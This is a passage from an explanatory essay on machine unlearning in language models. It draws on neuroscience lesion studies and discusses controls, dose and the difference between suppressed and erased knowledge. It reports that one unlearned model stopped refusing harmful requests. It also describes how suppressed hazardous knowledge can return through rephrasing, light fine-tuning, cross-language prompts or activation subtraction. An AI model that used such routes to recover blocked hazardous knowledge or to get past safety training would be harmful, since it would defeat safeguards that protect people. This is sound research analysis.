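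The researchers recorded activity in HVC while they destroyed Nif on one side of the brain with an electric current. The procedure worked well enough in four of 11 birds. HVC's background activity dropped immediately and recovered over several hours. Some of the first songs were badly degraded, but by the second day the birds reliably sang as before, and by the third day HVC's activity during song had also returned to normal. The initial disturbance was greater in birds that had lost more of Nif, so the current itself probably did not cause it.

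A computer simulation suggested an explanation. HVC behaves like a chain of neurons in which each link sets off the next, and input from Nif helps the neurons reach the threshold for firing. Without this input, the chain runs slowly and often stops early. If each neuron then adjusts its threshold to restore its usual level of activity, the chain works again. As the simulation predicted, real birds with Nif lesions sang more slowly and broke off more often at first. Otchy and colleagues could not rule out other mechanisms, however, and they had no comparable evidence about which circuits were disturbed in the rats.

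An immediate deficit shows that a behaviour depends on a region's activity at that moment, but it does not show that the region stores the skill. Otchy and colleagues call a region permissive if its activity only has to be present, and instructive if it supplies information or computation that the behaviour needs and that is not available elsewhere.

### A model straight after unlearning

Something similar can happen in a language model. It processes text in layers, each of which reads from a running total called the residual stream and adds its own result. If unlearning alters an early layer, later layers receive input unlike any they were trained on, even if their own weights are unchanged. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* describes this effect for RMU, the method that scrambles a model's internal activity on the forget set. The altered layers flood the residual stream with "junk".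 Removing it restored most of the model's coherence on hazardous topics and a significant part of its hazardous knowledge. Some of the knowledge did not come back, which suggests that RMU also does something deeper.

Unlike a finch's brain, a model readjusts only if someone trains it further. Suppose a model answers 80 percent of fractions questions correctly, 45 percent straight after gradient ascent on cookery books, and 74 percent after further training on text that contains neither recipes nor fractions. The model regained most of its ability without recipes, so most of the initial drop can't have come from losing what the recipes taught it. Only the remaining 6 points might reflect such a loss. Testing the model only straight after unlearning would have been like testing the rats only under muscimol.

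### How far the damage spreads

In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) measured how unlearning one subject affects others. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten subjects and built 100 forget sets of 50 passages each. They unlearned each set separately in two language models, using three methods at fixed settings. With gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity rose on average to 5.2 times its original level on the forget set, 3.8 times on other passages about the same subject and 2.4 times on passages about different subjects. The other two methods did far less damage, but they also affected the forget set most and different subjects least.

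Su and colleagues also gave the gradient-ascent models multiple-choice questions based on the passages. Accuracy fell by 9.3 percentage points on the forgotten passages, 3.6 on other passages about the same subject and 2.9 on passages about other subjects. The damage was real but much smaller than the perplexities might suggest.

Leaving 50 passages out of a model's training data would hardly affect its knowledge of unrelated subjects, so if unlearning those passages harms that knowledge, nearly all the harm must be method error. This undermines the reasoning of Zhao and colleagues, who found that unlearning mathematics articles harmed physics far more than law and took this as a sign of precision. But nonspecific damage also fades with distance from the forget set, so the pattern does not show that the model learned its physics from mathematical text. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for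 Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) cites two recent benchmarks besides *PreUnlearn* in which standard methods struggled to suppress hazardous answers without harming closely related, harmless expertise.

### Models that stop answering

Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, made the chat model Zephyr-7B unlearn Wikipedia's biology articles with LLMU, a method that combines gradient ascent with a term for preserving the model's behaviour on other text. The model's accuracy on four-option biology questions fell from 65 to 7 percent. A model that knew no biology could get about 25 percent by guessing, so ignorance does not explain such a low score. Often, the model had stopped giving an answer. When it did answer, it was right 47 percent of the time, although it may have answered mainly the easier questions. Doshi and Stickland had looked for settings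 that brought accuracy below 20 percent, which favours models that don't answer. The same model's perplexity on ordinary web text rose from 7.9 to about two billion.

Unlearning can also make a model more compliant. The forum post *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* examines six versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each of which had unlearned hazardous biology by a different method. The original model refused 98 percent of a set of harmful requests, but one of the six versions refused none. A researcher who didn't know about this side effect might conclude that the model had learned to refuse from biology texts.

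A model's answers may have changed after unlearning even when they look normal. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to detect whether a model had undergone unlearning. These could be right more than 90 percent of the time even when the questions had nothing to do with the forgotten data. Larger models were easier to detect. The classifiers worked on either the text of the answers or the model's internal activity, and the traces were clearest in the activity just before the output, according to their poster on the work. Researchers therefore can't assume that unlearning has left unrelated behaviour alone, though detection alone does not prove damage, since a classifier might also be able to distinguish the original model from one retrained without the data.

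*Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks* (Deepak, Mou and colleagues, 2025) points out that someone may be able to infer what a model was made to unlearn, even if they cannot retrieve the knowledge itself. A model that had never seen the data would carry no such trace.

### What a stable benchmark score can hide

Researchers often argue that unlearning was specific because the model's score on a broad benchmark barely changed. A common choice is MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. If a model fell from 60 percent to chance in one subject and stayed the same in the others, its average would drop by only 0.6 points.

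Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, looked for damage that benchmarks miss. They tested four unlearning methods, none of which changed the MMLU score by more than 2.3 points. They then wrote harmless questions using keywords from the forget set. If the forget set explained how to mix a bomb, for example, a question might be about mixing cake ingredients. Another language model graded the answers from 1 to 10. None of the original models' answers got the lowest grade, but 32 to 75 percent of the unlearned models' answers did, depending on the method.

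Ko and colleagues also trained a language model to search for questions that an unlearned model would answer badly. Up to 98.7 percent of the unlearned model's answers to these questions got the lowest grade, although the original model had answered them well. This percentage is a poor guide to how often the model fails in ordinary use, because the search kept only questions that had produced very bad answers. The questions built from keywords are a fairer sample. Still, the search shows that a model can have serious gaps even when its MMLU score is stable. The gaps were also hard to repair. When Ko and colleagues added the questions they had found to the retain set and repeated the unlearning, a new search found new gaps.

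The choice of retain set can also inflate a benchmark score. Three of the four methods used questions from the TruthfulQA benchmark as their retain set, and their scores on that benchmark went up. The damage showed up on some other benchmarks. With LLMU, accuracy on easy science questions fell from 80 to 69 percent.

Multiple-choice tests can also miss damage to a model's writing, because they can be scored by checking which of four options the model gives the highest probability, without having it write anything. In the forum post, two of the unlearned Llama models scored about 55 percent on MMLU but produced incoherent text. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) looks for a related problem in models that also process images, by testing generic wording patterns that harmless answers share with answers in the forget set.

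To rule out damage to a particular behaviour, a researcher needs tests that resemble it in subject, difficulty and form. A stable score on multiple-choice history questions, for example, is weak evidence that a model's ability to write proofs is undamaged.

### Sham lesions and amnesic probing

In animal research, a sham lesion is an operation that follows the same steps as the real one but spares the target. The saline injections in rats and the injections above Nif served a similar purpose. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) devised an equivalent for language models in *Amnesic Probing*.

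They wanted to know whether BERT, an early language model, uses grammatical information to predict words. BERT represents each word of a sentence as a long list of numbers, or vector, $h$. Elazar and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify a word's part of speech from its vector. The classifier gives a direction $w$ along which, for example, nouns differ from other words. They removed this direction from the vectors:

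$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{w \cdot w}\, w$$

Elazar and colleagues repeatedly trained classifiers and removed directions from the model's vectors until new classifiers could do no better than always choosing the most common answer. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions and checked whether that did as much harm. Their method leaves the weights unchanged and tests which information the model uses rather than which data it learned from, but the same control would suit an unlearning experiment.

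"Amnesic Probing" tested BERT on predicting words it could already see, so its accuracy started at 94 percent. Removing 585 directions associated with detailed parts of speech cut accuracy to 12 percent. Removing 585 random directions cut it to 56 percent, so nearly half of the drop could have come simply from removing so much information. A second check gave BERT the missing grammatical labels and trained its output layer to use them. Accuracy returned to 93 percent for parts of speech but only to 74 percent for grammatical relations (such as subject and object), so removing the directions for grammatical relations had also removed other useful information.

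Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment with the original method and with more precise ones. Mean projection removes just one direction per category, which it finds by comparing the average vector of that category with the average of all the others. The table gives BERT's accuracy after each kind of removal, in percent:

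| Feature | Original method | Same number of random directions | Mean projection | Same number of random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 8.7 | 4.7 | 79.5 | 94.0 |
| Detailed parts of speech | 14.6 | 4.9 | 65.4 | 93.9 |
| Broad parts of speech | 73.0 | 90.2 | 86.9 | 94.1 |

With the original method, random removal did more harm than targeted removal for two of the three features, so the experiment provided no evidence that BERT uses them. With mean projection, targeted removal did more harm every time. LEACE, another precise method, gave similar results. Without the random control, the original method would have suggested that removing detailed parts of speech lowers accuracy by about 80 points, whereas mean projection gives a figure of 29. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, notes that amnesic probing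 assumes researchers can remove the target information surgically. The random control tests that assumption.

### Control forget sets and the problem of dose

The closest thing to a sham lesion in an unlearning experiment is a control forget set. This is a collection of data that should be irrelevant to the behaviour, which the researcher unlearns by the same method and at the same dose, meaning the strength of the intervention. If $F$ is the data of interest and $C$ is the control, the effect to report is

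$$B(\text{unlearned } F) - B(\text{unlearned } C)$$

Suppose a model's accuracy on fractions falls from 80 to 50 percent after it unlearns recipes, but to 55 percent if it unlearns gardening guides instead. Then only 5 of the 30 lost points are specific to the recipes. The comparison excludes harm that any unlearning of this strength would do.

The control works only if forgetting it is as likely as forgetting $F$ to cause nonspecific damage to the behaviour. Since damage fades with distance, forgetting love poems would probably disturb arithmetic less than forgetting recipes, even if the model had learned no arithmetic from either. Recipes are full of quantities, so the control should be too, but a text full of quantities may also have taught the model some arithmetic. One could choose the control partly by predicted damage. Su and colleagues trained a program to predict the spread of damage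 from features such as the similarity of two texts. For gradient ascent on Llama, its best version explained about 71 percent of the variation on a subject that was not in its training data.

A random sample of the training data may seem like a neutral control, but it isn't. Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, explain why. A model retrained without a random sample would do about as well on that sample as on any other new data from the same source. If $\text{Acc}_T$ is its accuracy on new data and $\text{Acc}_F$ its accuracy on a random forget set of $|F|$ examples, then

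$$P\left(|\text{Acc}_T - \text{Acc}_F| \geq \epsilon\right) \leq 2\exp(-2|F|\epsilon^2)$$

With 1,000 examples, the chance of a gap of 5 percentage points or more is at most 1.3 percent. So gradient ascent that makes the model fail on the sample moves it away from the retraining reference and tends to harm it in general. A random sample also includes some of the data that produced the behaviour. Both problems can make the control look harmful enough to hide a real effect of $F$.

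Making the doses equal is just as difficult. The obvious solution is to unlearn both sets until the model does equally badly on each. But forget sets vary greatly in how hard they are to unlearn, so this may require more or larger steps for one than for the other. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, show how much damage equal scores can conceal. They put the language model Yi-6B through 100 successive rounds of unlearning on scientific abstracts and code, once with small steps and once with steps six times as large. Afterwards they gave both models a brief round of further training:

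| Model | Accuracy on forget set (%) | Accuracy on retain set (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.9 | 65.5 |
| Unlearned with small steps | 9.1 | 6.2 |
| Unlearned with large steps | 9.0 | 6.2 |
| Small steps, then further training | 81.1 | 64.8 |
| Large steps, then further training | 1.7 | 1.6 |

The two unlearned models looked almost identical, but one recovered completely and the other could not be repaired. Matching models by the size of the weight change instead of the loss is also unreliable, because a small change to important weights can do more harm than a large change to unimportant ones. It seems safest to match the loss in one comparison and the weight change in another, and to trust only conclusions that hold in both.

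Su and colleagues correct for dose after the fact. They divide the damage on an evaluation text by the amount of forgetting on the forget set. If unlearning multiplies the perplexity of the evaluation text by $r_e$ and that of the forget set by $r_f$, the ratio is

$$\rho = \frac{\ln r_e}{\ln r_f}$$

A ratio of 0 means no damage to the evaluation text, and a ratio of 1 means as much damage as to the forget set. The average figures for gradient ascent on Llama give a ratio of 0.81 for the same subject and 0.54 for different subjects. The correction assumes that damage grows in proportion to forgetting, which may not be true if a model suddenly breaks down beyond a certain dose.

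### Several doses and comparable tasks

Researchers can detect such a breakdown with a dose-response curve, by unlearning the data at several strengths and testing the behaviour each time, along with some unrelated ones. A general collapse is an unlikely explanation if the behaviour declines at low doses while the others hold steady, but a likely one if they all decline together at a high dose. With gradient ascent, there may be no useful dose between those that barely change the model and those that break it. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues compared unlearned image classifiers with retrained ones and found that most settings did one or the other. A few runs on small random forget sets seemed to succeed, but choosing the settings and knowing when to stop would have required the retrained models.

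Murata and colleagues found that their attributions for image generators changed little with dose once the dose was high enough. Their method and retraining identified the same class as most influential for 61 percent of the images after 10 passes through the data, 73 percent after 20 and 72 percent after 50. Reducing the weight of the forget loss to a tenth of its usual value lowered agreement from 73 to 52 percent.

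However, a smooth dose-response curve doesn't prove that the effect is specific. Larger doses of muscimol impaired the rats more, even though they could perform the skill without the motor cortex.

Unrelated behaviours are a useful comparison only if they are about as difficult as the one under study. Disturbing a system often impairs hard tasks first and may have no visible effect on easy ones, just as SM's intact left hemisphere seemed normal until he had to tell objects apart. A model might score 80 percent on both fractions and questions about maps before unlearning recipes, then do worse only on fractions. Difficulty alone would then be a less plausible explanation for the drop. But tests with equal scores may not be equally fragile, because one may require a single fact and the other five steps of reasoning, any of which can go wrong. Comparing the effects of two forget sets on two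 behaviours helps with this, but it introduces other problems.

### Recovery training without the forgotten content

Recovery training continues the model's training on text that contains neither the forgotten data nor examples of the behaviour. If the behaviour returns, missing knowledge probably did not cause its loss. In the forum post, all six unlearned models were trained on school mathematics problems, which have little to do with the biology they had unlearned. Before this training, the model unlearned with a method called GradDiff scored 25 percent on MMLU, which is chance level. Afterwards it scored 55 percent, and its score on hazardous biology rose from 26 to 54 percent. Both scores rose by about the same amount, so general damage probably caused much of the original biology deficit.

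The biology score of the model unlearned with RMU, by contrast, rose from 28 to 70 percent, while its MMLU score fell from 63 to 59 percent. Repair of general damage can't explain that, so the model presumably still had the knowledge and RMU had blocked it. Recovery training can therefore show that a deficit was reversible without showing why. Hints can sometimes help establish whether the underlying ability is intact.

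The content of the training text matters because the model may relearn the forgotten material from it. Doshi and Stickland trained their unlearned models on ordinary web pages, and Zephyr's biology score rose from 7 percent to its original 65 percent. The model could have relearned a little biology from those pages, but 100 steps were usually enough for a full recovery, so relearning is unlikely to explain most of it. In the fractions example, even a few pages of school arithmetic among the retained text would spoil the test. The researcher should also give the original model the same extra training, because it may change an undamaged model's score too.

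If the behaviour does not return, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may have lost what it learned from the forgotten data or the procedure may have done lasting damage, as it did to the Yi-6B model unlearned with large steps. The first explanation is better supported if comparable abilities recover after the same training and the behaviour returns in a model that unlearned a control forget set.

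## Suppressed knowledge and removed knowledge

The model unlearned with RMU regained most of its biology knowledge after training on school mathematics, so unlearning had apparently blocked that knowledge without erasing it. Neuropsychologists make the same distinction for people who lose the meanings of words. *Semantic Dementia Shows both Storage and Access Disorders of Semantic Memory* explains that stored information is lost in a storage disorder, while in an access disorder it survives but the patient has trouble reaching it. Thompson, Robson and colleagues (2015), in *Varieties of semantic ‘access’ deficit in Wernicke’s aphasia and semantic aphasia*, contrast semantic dementia, a disease that gradually destroys concepts, with other brain damage that leaves knowledge in place but hard to retrieve.

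Suppressed and removed knowledge are difficult to tell apart because a failed attempt to remember looks the same in both cases. According to *From Augustine of Hippo’s Memory Systems to Our Modern Taxonomy*, the neuropsychologists Warrington and Shallice took variable performance as a sign of an access disorder. A patient who can name a kettle on Monday but not on Tuesday probably still knows what a kettle is. But some patients have both an access disorder and a loss of stored knowledge.

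Some memories that seem lost come back after a reminder. In *Forgetting, Reminding, and Remembering*, de Hoz, Martin and Morris (2004) trained rats to find a platform hidden under the water of a pool. They then destroyed part of the hippocampus in some rats, nearly all of it in others, and gave the rest a sham operation. In the first test, the rats with partial damage searched the correct side of the pool no more than the opposite side. At the end of the test, each rat was allowed to climb onto a platform, placed in the original location for some rats and on the opposite side for others. An hour later, the rats with partial damage favoured the original side, equally so whichever side the platform had just been on. Rats that had just found the platform on the opposite side could not have learned the original location from it, so the memory must have survived the operation. Rats with almost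 no hippocampus left showed no memory in either test.

For a trained model, removal has a precise definition. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, use the founding of the World Health Organization in 1948 as an example. Imagine a second world in which the founding took place in 1949 and developers trained the same model on that world's texts. If unlearning removes the fact, nobody can tell from the weights which of the two worlds the model came from. In symbols,

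$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$$

where $Y$ is the answer to the question, $\theta$ stands for the trained weights and $U(\theta)$ for the weights after unlearning. $I$ is the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The definition suits only facts that one cannot guess from general knowledge. Under suppression, the weights still contain information about the answer. Since nobody can simply read a fact off billions of weights, researchers have to look for indirect signs.

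### How suppression misleads

Suppose a researcher makes a model unlearn a set of cookery books, and the model then answers every question about fractions with "I don't know". Everything the model learned from the recipes and from school textbooks may still be in its weights. The experiment shows which behaviour the procedure blocked, but it does not establish that the recipes were the source of the ability.

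Researchers can just as easily make the opposite mistake of attributing an ability to other data when the procedure never removed what the recipes had contributed. They might do so if the model fails on the questions used in unlearning but answers reworded versions correctly. Likewise, blocking the name of an algorithm may leave the ability to carry it out.

Doshi and Stickland found that rephrasing a question in simple ways, or putting five worked examples before it, could raise an unlearned model's accuracy more than tenfold. Unlearning experiments therefore need held-out probes whose wording appeared in neither training nor unlearning.

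*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for this dependence on wording. The researchers used TOFU, a benchmark of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Questions about an author's name all have much the same form, and the answers begin with a stock phrase such as "The full name of the author is". As unlearning went on, the loss on the stock phrase grew faster than the loss on the name, so the model had mainly become bad at starting the sentence. When the researchers paraphrased the questions in many different ways beforehand, unlearning affected the phrase and the name about equally.

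Image classifiers can have a similar weakness. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) adds slight noise to forgotten images and checks whether an unlearned classifier recognises them more readily than a retrained one. With some unlearning methods it did, which indicates that some knowledge of the images remained. Gradient ascent overcorrected, leaving a classifier that recognised the images less readily than the retrained one even without noise.

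Blocking more wordings and answers does not necessarily solve the problem. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) points out that narrow suppression lets knowledge leak out, while broad suppression also blocks answers that the remaining data support. Suppose the retraining reference would give a blocked answer with 30 percent probability because other texts make it plausible. A method that forces this probability below 5 percent departs from the reference.

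### Invented facts and retrained models

Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, measured how much knowledge survives rewording in models small enough to retrain. They made up facts about things that don't exist, so that no other text could contain or imply them. They then trained a finished model further on Wikipedia text mixed with eight of these facts, four to forget later and four to keep. They trained the retraining reference on the same material without the four facts to forget. The facts to keep made the task harder, since without them one could unlearn perfectly by restoring the model from before the extra training.

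Yang and Yeung used nine models from five open families, the largest with 1.7 billion weights. They ran each model with five random seeds, giving 45 combinations, or cells. In every cell they tried several unlearning methods at several strengths, which produced 820 unlearned candidates in total.

Researchers often judge such candidates by comparing their predictions with those of the reference on the wordings used in training. Yang and Yeung found that candidates that seemed adequate by this standard still retained the facts when tested with different wordings. On held-out paraphrases, the candidates' loss was on average 2.82 nats below the never-learned level, with a confidence interval from 2.48 to 3.16. A nat is the unit of a loss calculated with natural logarithms, and a lower loss means a higher probability for the right answer. A difference of 2.82 nats makes that probability about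 17 times (*e*^2.82) as high as expected from a model that had never learned the fact.

Choosing the candidate closest to the reference on the trained wordings doesn't help. In the 15 cells where Yang and Yeung compared selection rules, candidates chosen this way were on average 5.17 nats from the reference on held-out wordings.

#### Which methods come closest to the reference

The candidates came from two broad groups of methods. One group, which includes gradient ascent and negative preference optimization (NPO), pushes the model away from the facts. NPO does this by treating the forget set as examples of answers to avoid. The other group is meant to restore an earlier state. One method trains the model to reproduce the predictions it made on those facts before it learned them. Another trains a separate copy of the model on the forget set alone, then subtracts the resulting change in weights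 from the model.

Yang and Yeung compared the groups by their divergence from the reference, which is zero when two models assign identical probabilities. At similar levels of forgetting, the divergence was about 2 to 4 for the restoration methods, while for gradient ascent and NPO it was about 5 to 7, even after a search through 32 settings. Gradient ascent and NPO raised the loss on the forgotten facts far above the reference's. They also drove the loss on the retained facts almost to zero, compared with about 2.4 for the reference, so the unlearned models had memorised these facts much better than a retrained model would.

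However, these divergences were measured on the trained wordings, which Yang and Yeung found to be misleading. The method that restores old predictions often failed on held-out paraphrases too. Across this method, gradient ascent and NPO, 77 to 87 percent of candidates showed significant remaining knowledge. Subtracting the weight change made forgetting carry over to new wordings more often, but it damaged facts the model was meant to keep. The comparison is therefore good evidence that gradient ascent and NPO distort a model, but weaker evidence that restoring old predictions removes knowledge.

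#### How much retrained models differ from one another

Retraining is not perfectly repeatable because the low-precision arithmetic used in training varies slightly between runs. Yang and Yeung therefore built the reference model three times in one cell for each family and took the 90th percentile of the differences between these models on individual facts. Across the five families, this percentile had a median of 0.93 nats and ranged from 0.82 to 2.92.

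If the original model and a single retrained model differ by less than this on some fact, the difference can't be read as an origin effect, since another retraining might have produced a different result. The average of 2.82 nats is more secure than a figure for one fact because it covers hundreds of measurements. Averaging over many facts and several retrained models could reveal smaller effects, but with only three retrainings per family, even the estimate of the variation is rough.

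#### Why passing a screen isn't enough

Yang and Yeung also developed a screen that works without the reference. For each fact, they calculated how much the loss had changed compared with the base model, the copy from before the extra training:

$$\Delta = L_{\text{candidate}} - L_{\text{base}}$$

They compared this change for the four forgotten facts with that for 16 invented facts that none of the models had learned. If $\Delta$ was significantly lower for the forgotten facts, the candidate retained some information about them and failed the screen. In a separate check, the screen rejected the model that had not unlearned anything in all 45 cells and accepted the reference in 44. Of the 820 candidates, 498 failed.

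The other 322 are not necessarily equivalent to models that never learned the facts. A candidate passes if it shows no significant sign of remaining knowledge, and a weak test will miss many signs. Suppose the screen had used four comparison facts instead of 16. Eight facts can be divided into two groups of four in only 70 ways, so the lowest possible p-value would have been 1/70, or 0.014. That is too high to be significant after correcting for testing up to 20 candidates at once, so every candidate would have passed.

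Showing equivalence requires evidence that the remaining gap is small. Among the candidates that passed with 16 comparison facts, the median gap was 1.93 nats, about twice the typical variation between retrained models. Only 28 percent had gaps that were demonstrably within that variation.

The screen also can't detect a loss that is too high. To show this, Yang and Yeung took the original model, with its knowledge intact, and subtracted 10 from its raw scores for the forgotten answers before it converted those scores to probabilities. This crude block passed the screen in 28 of the 45 cells. In 12 of those, it also passed their other tests of the model's outputs, including one for equivalence.

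### Networks with readable weights

In very small networks, researchers can see directly whether unlearning has left knowledge in the weights. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer networks to respond when at least one of several logical clauses is satisfied. A clause is a set of input variables, and it is satisfied when all of them are true. After training, the variables of each clause appear as a recognisable pattern in the first layer's weights.

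The researchers unlearned one clause, or sometimes two, with three methods: gradient ascent, subtracting a weight change as Yang and Yeung did, and distillation. In distillation, a new network with random starting weights learned to imitate the old one without examples of the target clause. The researchers tuned the methods so that the network stopped recognising the target clause but still recognised the others. They then retrained the networks, either on the target clause or only on other clauses.

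The table shows how far the target's weight pattern had moved, on a scale where 0 means the same pattern and 1 means an unrelated one. It also gives the median number of passes through the data before the network again recognised 80 percent of the target cases. Training stopped after 60 passes.

| Method | Distance from original pattern | Passes, training on target clause | Passes, training on other clauses |
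|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 to 0.002 | 7 | 37 (54% never recovered) |
| Subtracting a weight change | 0.004 to 0.017 | 10 | 14 (17% never recovered) |
| Distillation | 0.99 to 1.01 | 17 | None recovered |

Gradient ascent and subtraction left the pattern almost untouched, although the networks behaved as if it were gone. Training on other clauses often brought the target back, even though the clauses in these runs shared no variables and such training should not have taught the networks the target. With subtraction, the weights moved in almost exactly the opposite direction to the change made by unlearning, which random drift would not explain. This happened less consistently with gradient ascent.

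These networks are far simpler than language models, and a clause is much more clearly defined than a fact about the world. But unlike the larger experiments, they let researchers examine the stored knowledge without relying on the model's answers to questions.

### Recovery across languages

Multilingual models provide another test of how deep unlearning goes, because they can learn a fact in one language, unlearn it in a second and answer a question about it in a third. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) translated TOFU into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. Their main unlearning method trains the model to prefer replies such as "I don't know" to the true answer.

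After Qwen2.5-7B learned about the authors in English, it scored 93 percent on English questions about them. Unlearning the facts in English lowered this score by 90 points, but unlearning them in German lowered it by only 17 points, and in Chinese by 7. So if a researcher had unlearned the German texts and then tested the model in English, most of the knowledge would have seemed to come from elsewhere.

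Conversely, a model that had learned the facts in Turkish lost 55 points in Turkish after unlearning in English. Before unlearning, it had scored 99 percent in Turkish but only 11 percent in English. It had not learned the facts from English texts about these authors, so a researcher who took the drop as evidence that it had would have been wrong.

Xiang and colleagues found that unlearning had barely changed how the model represented the questions in its early and middle layers. Most of the change was in the later layers, where the model turns its internal representations into words. They then tried to undo the unlearning without training the model further. They made another copy of the model unlearn a different group of authors, recorded how this shifted its internal activity, and subtracted that shift from the first unlearned model's activity while it answered questions. Qwen recovered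 about 50 percent of the lost knowledge, and Google's Gemma 2 about 90 percent. Subtracting random shifts recovered much less.

This is strong evidence of suppression, since a shift calculated from other authors can't contain the missing facts. But the researchers chose the shift's strength using the forgotten questions, so the percentages are upper limits. Gradient ascent and NPO gave similar results to training a model to say "I don't know", although that method seems especially likely to suppress knowledge.

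*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) makes a theoretical case for the same conclusion. It divides a model into a main body that builds internal representations and a final part that turns them into outputs. Making the final part insensitive to a fact can hide that fact almost completely from anyone who sees only the outputs, even though the representations still contain it.

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) counts knowledge as erased rather than suppressed if no prompt, password or other trigger brings it back while the weights stay the same. By that standard, RMU and NPO erase knowledge. The paper's method for reading knowledge from a model's internal activity also recovered no more about unlearned items than about items the model had never known. The paper accepts that light further training can restore some of the knowledge.

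The stricter definition, in terms of weights, is more useful for questions about origins, because data can keep influencing a model in ways that no prompt reveals. Failing to find knowledge with a classifier trained on a model's internal activity is also weak evidence that the knowledge was removed. Deeb and Roger point out that simple classifiers of this kind do poorly on RMU models, even though people can still get the knowledge out with carefully written prompts.

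### What fast relearning shows

If knowledge is still in the weights, a model should need less training to express it again than to learn it for the first time. Researchers therefore often use relearning speed to check whether unlearning has worked. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this test can reveal that a model's outputs do not.

Researchers trained one language model with 100 million weights on English and Korean text and another on the English text alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model on both languages until their outputs were nearly identical. Next, they gave both models 500 steps of training on Korean, and the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. As a control, they trained a network with random starting weights to imitate the English-only model, and it learned Korean about as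 fast as the English-only model. The two imitators behaved alike before the Korean training, so the difference must have come from what was left in the bilingual model's weights.

The comparison with a model that never had the knowledge is essential because fast relearning may reflect related knowledge instead of a stored trace. A model that knows French and Spanish will learn Italian quickly even if it has never seen an Italian sentence. Kodama and colleagues' distilled networks, in which the target clause had left no visible pattern, needed only 17 passes to learn it from examples. That might have looked suspiciously fast if the figures for the other methods, 7 and 10, had not been available.

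Mandal and Gottwald (2025), in *UNO*, compared relearning in unlearned image generators with relearning in a retrained reference model. They trained each generator for 50 steps on 20 examples of the forgotten class and measured how much that class's share of the generated images changed. They then divided the unlearned model's change by the retrained model's, so a score above 1 means that the unlearned model recovered more. For photographs of faces, models that had unlearned male faces scored between 1.33 and 1.53, which points to a remaining trace. For handwritten digits, the scores were between 0 and 0.32.

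Mandal and Gottwald take the low scores as a sign of successful unlearning. But a model that had simply lost the data would score about 1, like the reference. A score near zero means that the model has become harder to teach. Gradient ascent, which scored zero, had ruined the generated images, so slow relearning can be a symptom of damage. Each score comes from a single run, so small differences between them mean little.

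Deeb and Roger avoid the problem of speed by retraining the model on some of the forgotten facts and testing it on others. In one experiment, they made a model unlearn the years of many 20th-century events, retrained it on four fifths of them and tested it on the rest. Knowing the year of one event hardly helps in guessing the year of another, so if the model gets the remaining years right, it must have kept them. Across several kinds of facts from pretraining and three unlearning methods, the models reached at least 88 percent of the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. The tests were multiple-choice, so guessing alone would recover some of that accuracy, but far less than 88 percent.

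Their results also suggest that facts taught in a short extra training phase are easier to remove than facts learned in pretraining. Yang and Yeung, like the studies based on TOFU, taught their facts in such a phase, so they may underestimate how much knowledge from pretraining would survive attempts to remove it.

If relearning doesn't bring back the missing knowledge, the choice of relearning text may be the reason. Yoon and colleagues used 50 steps of gradient ascent to make their TOFU model forget a set of authors. Training it on other facts about those authors did not bring back their names. Training it on questions of the same form about different authors brought the names back after a few steps. This second text contained none of the missing names, but it repaired the stock phrases that unlearning had disrupted. A researcher who had tried only the first text might have concluded that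 the names were gone.

### Attribution after suppression

An unlearned model can give the right value for the origin effect even if the knowledge is only suppressed and remains in its weights. The effect is a difference in behaviour, so the model only has to behave like the retraining reference. For example, one could use the outputs of Lee and colleagues' imitation of the English-only model to measure how much the Korean text had contributed to the original model's abilities, though the result would no longer hold once somebody trained the imitation further. But Lee and colleagues achieved this match by training on the outputs of a model that had never seen Korean. Most unlearning experiments have no such model, and good results on the trained wordings can't replace it.

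A forgetting experiment can often still support the claim that the behaviour depends on certain content, provided that the model fails when tested in many wordings and languages while its other abilities stay intact. If the knowledge later returns without anyone teaching it again, some part of the training data must have supplied it, but the recovery doesn't reveal which part.

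## Compensation and overlapping sources

After unlearning a set of cookery books, a model may still answer 80 percent of fractions questions correctly. The simplest explanation is that the recipes had taught it nothing about fractions. But they may have taught it a good deal, with something else making up for the loss. This compensation can take three forms:

- Self-repair: other components of the network take over immediately, while the model is answering a question.
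- Rebuilding: training on the retain set restores the ability during unlearning.
- Overlapping sources: other data, such as school textbooks, taught the model the same thing.

Self-repair and rebuilding can hide a contribution that the recipes made. When sources overlap, however, the experiment's result is correct, because a model trained without the recipes would also have scored 80 percent.

### Self-repair

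In the best-studied example of compensation, a language model should continue the words "Anna and Tom went to the park, and Tom threw the ball to" with "Anna". *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) explains how the smallest version of GPT-2 does this using attention heads, components that carry information from one position in a text to another. Some heads, called name movers, copy "Anna" to the end of the sentence. When the researchers disabled the name movers, other heads that do not normally copy the name started doing so.

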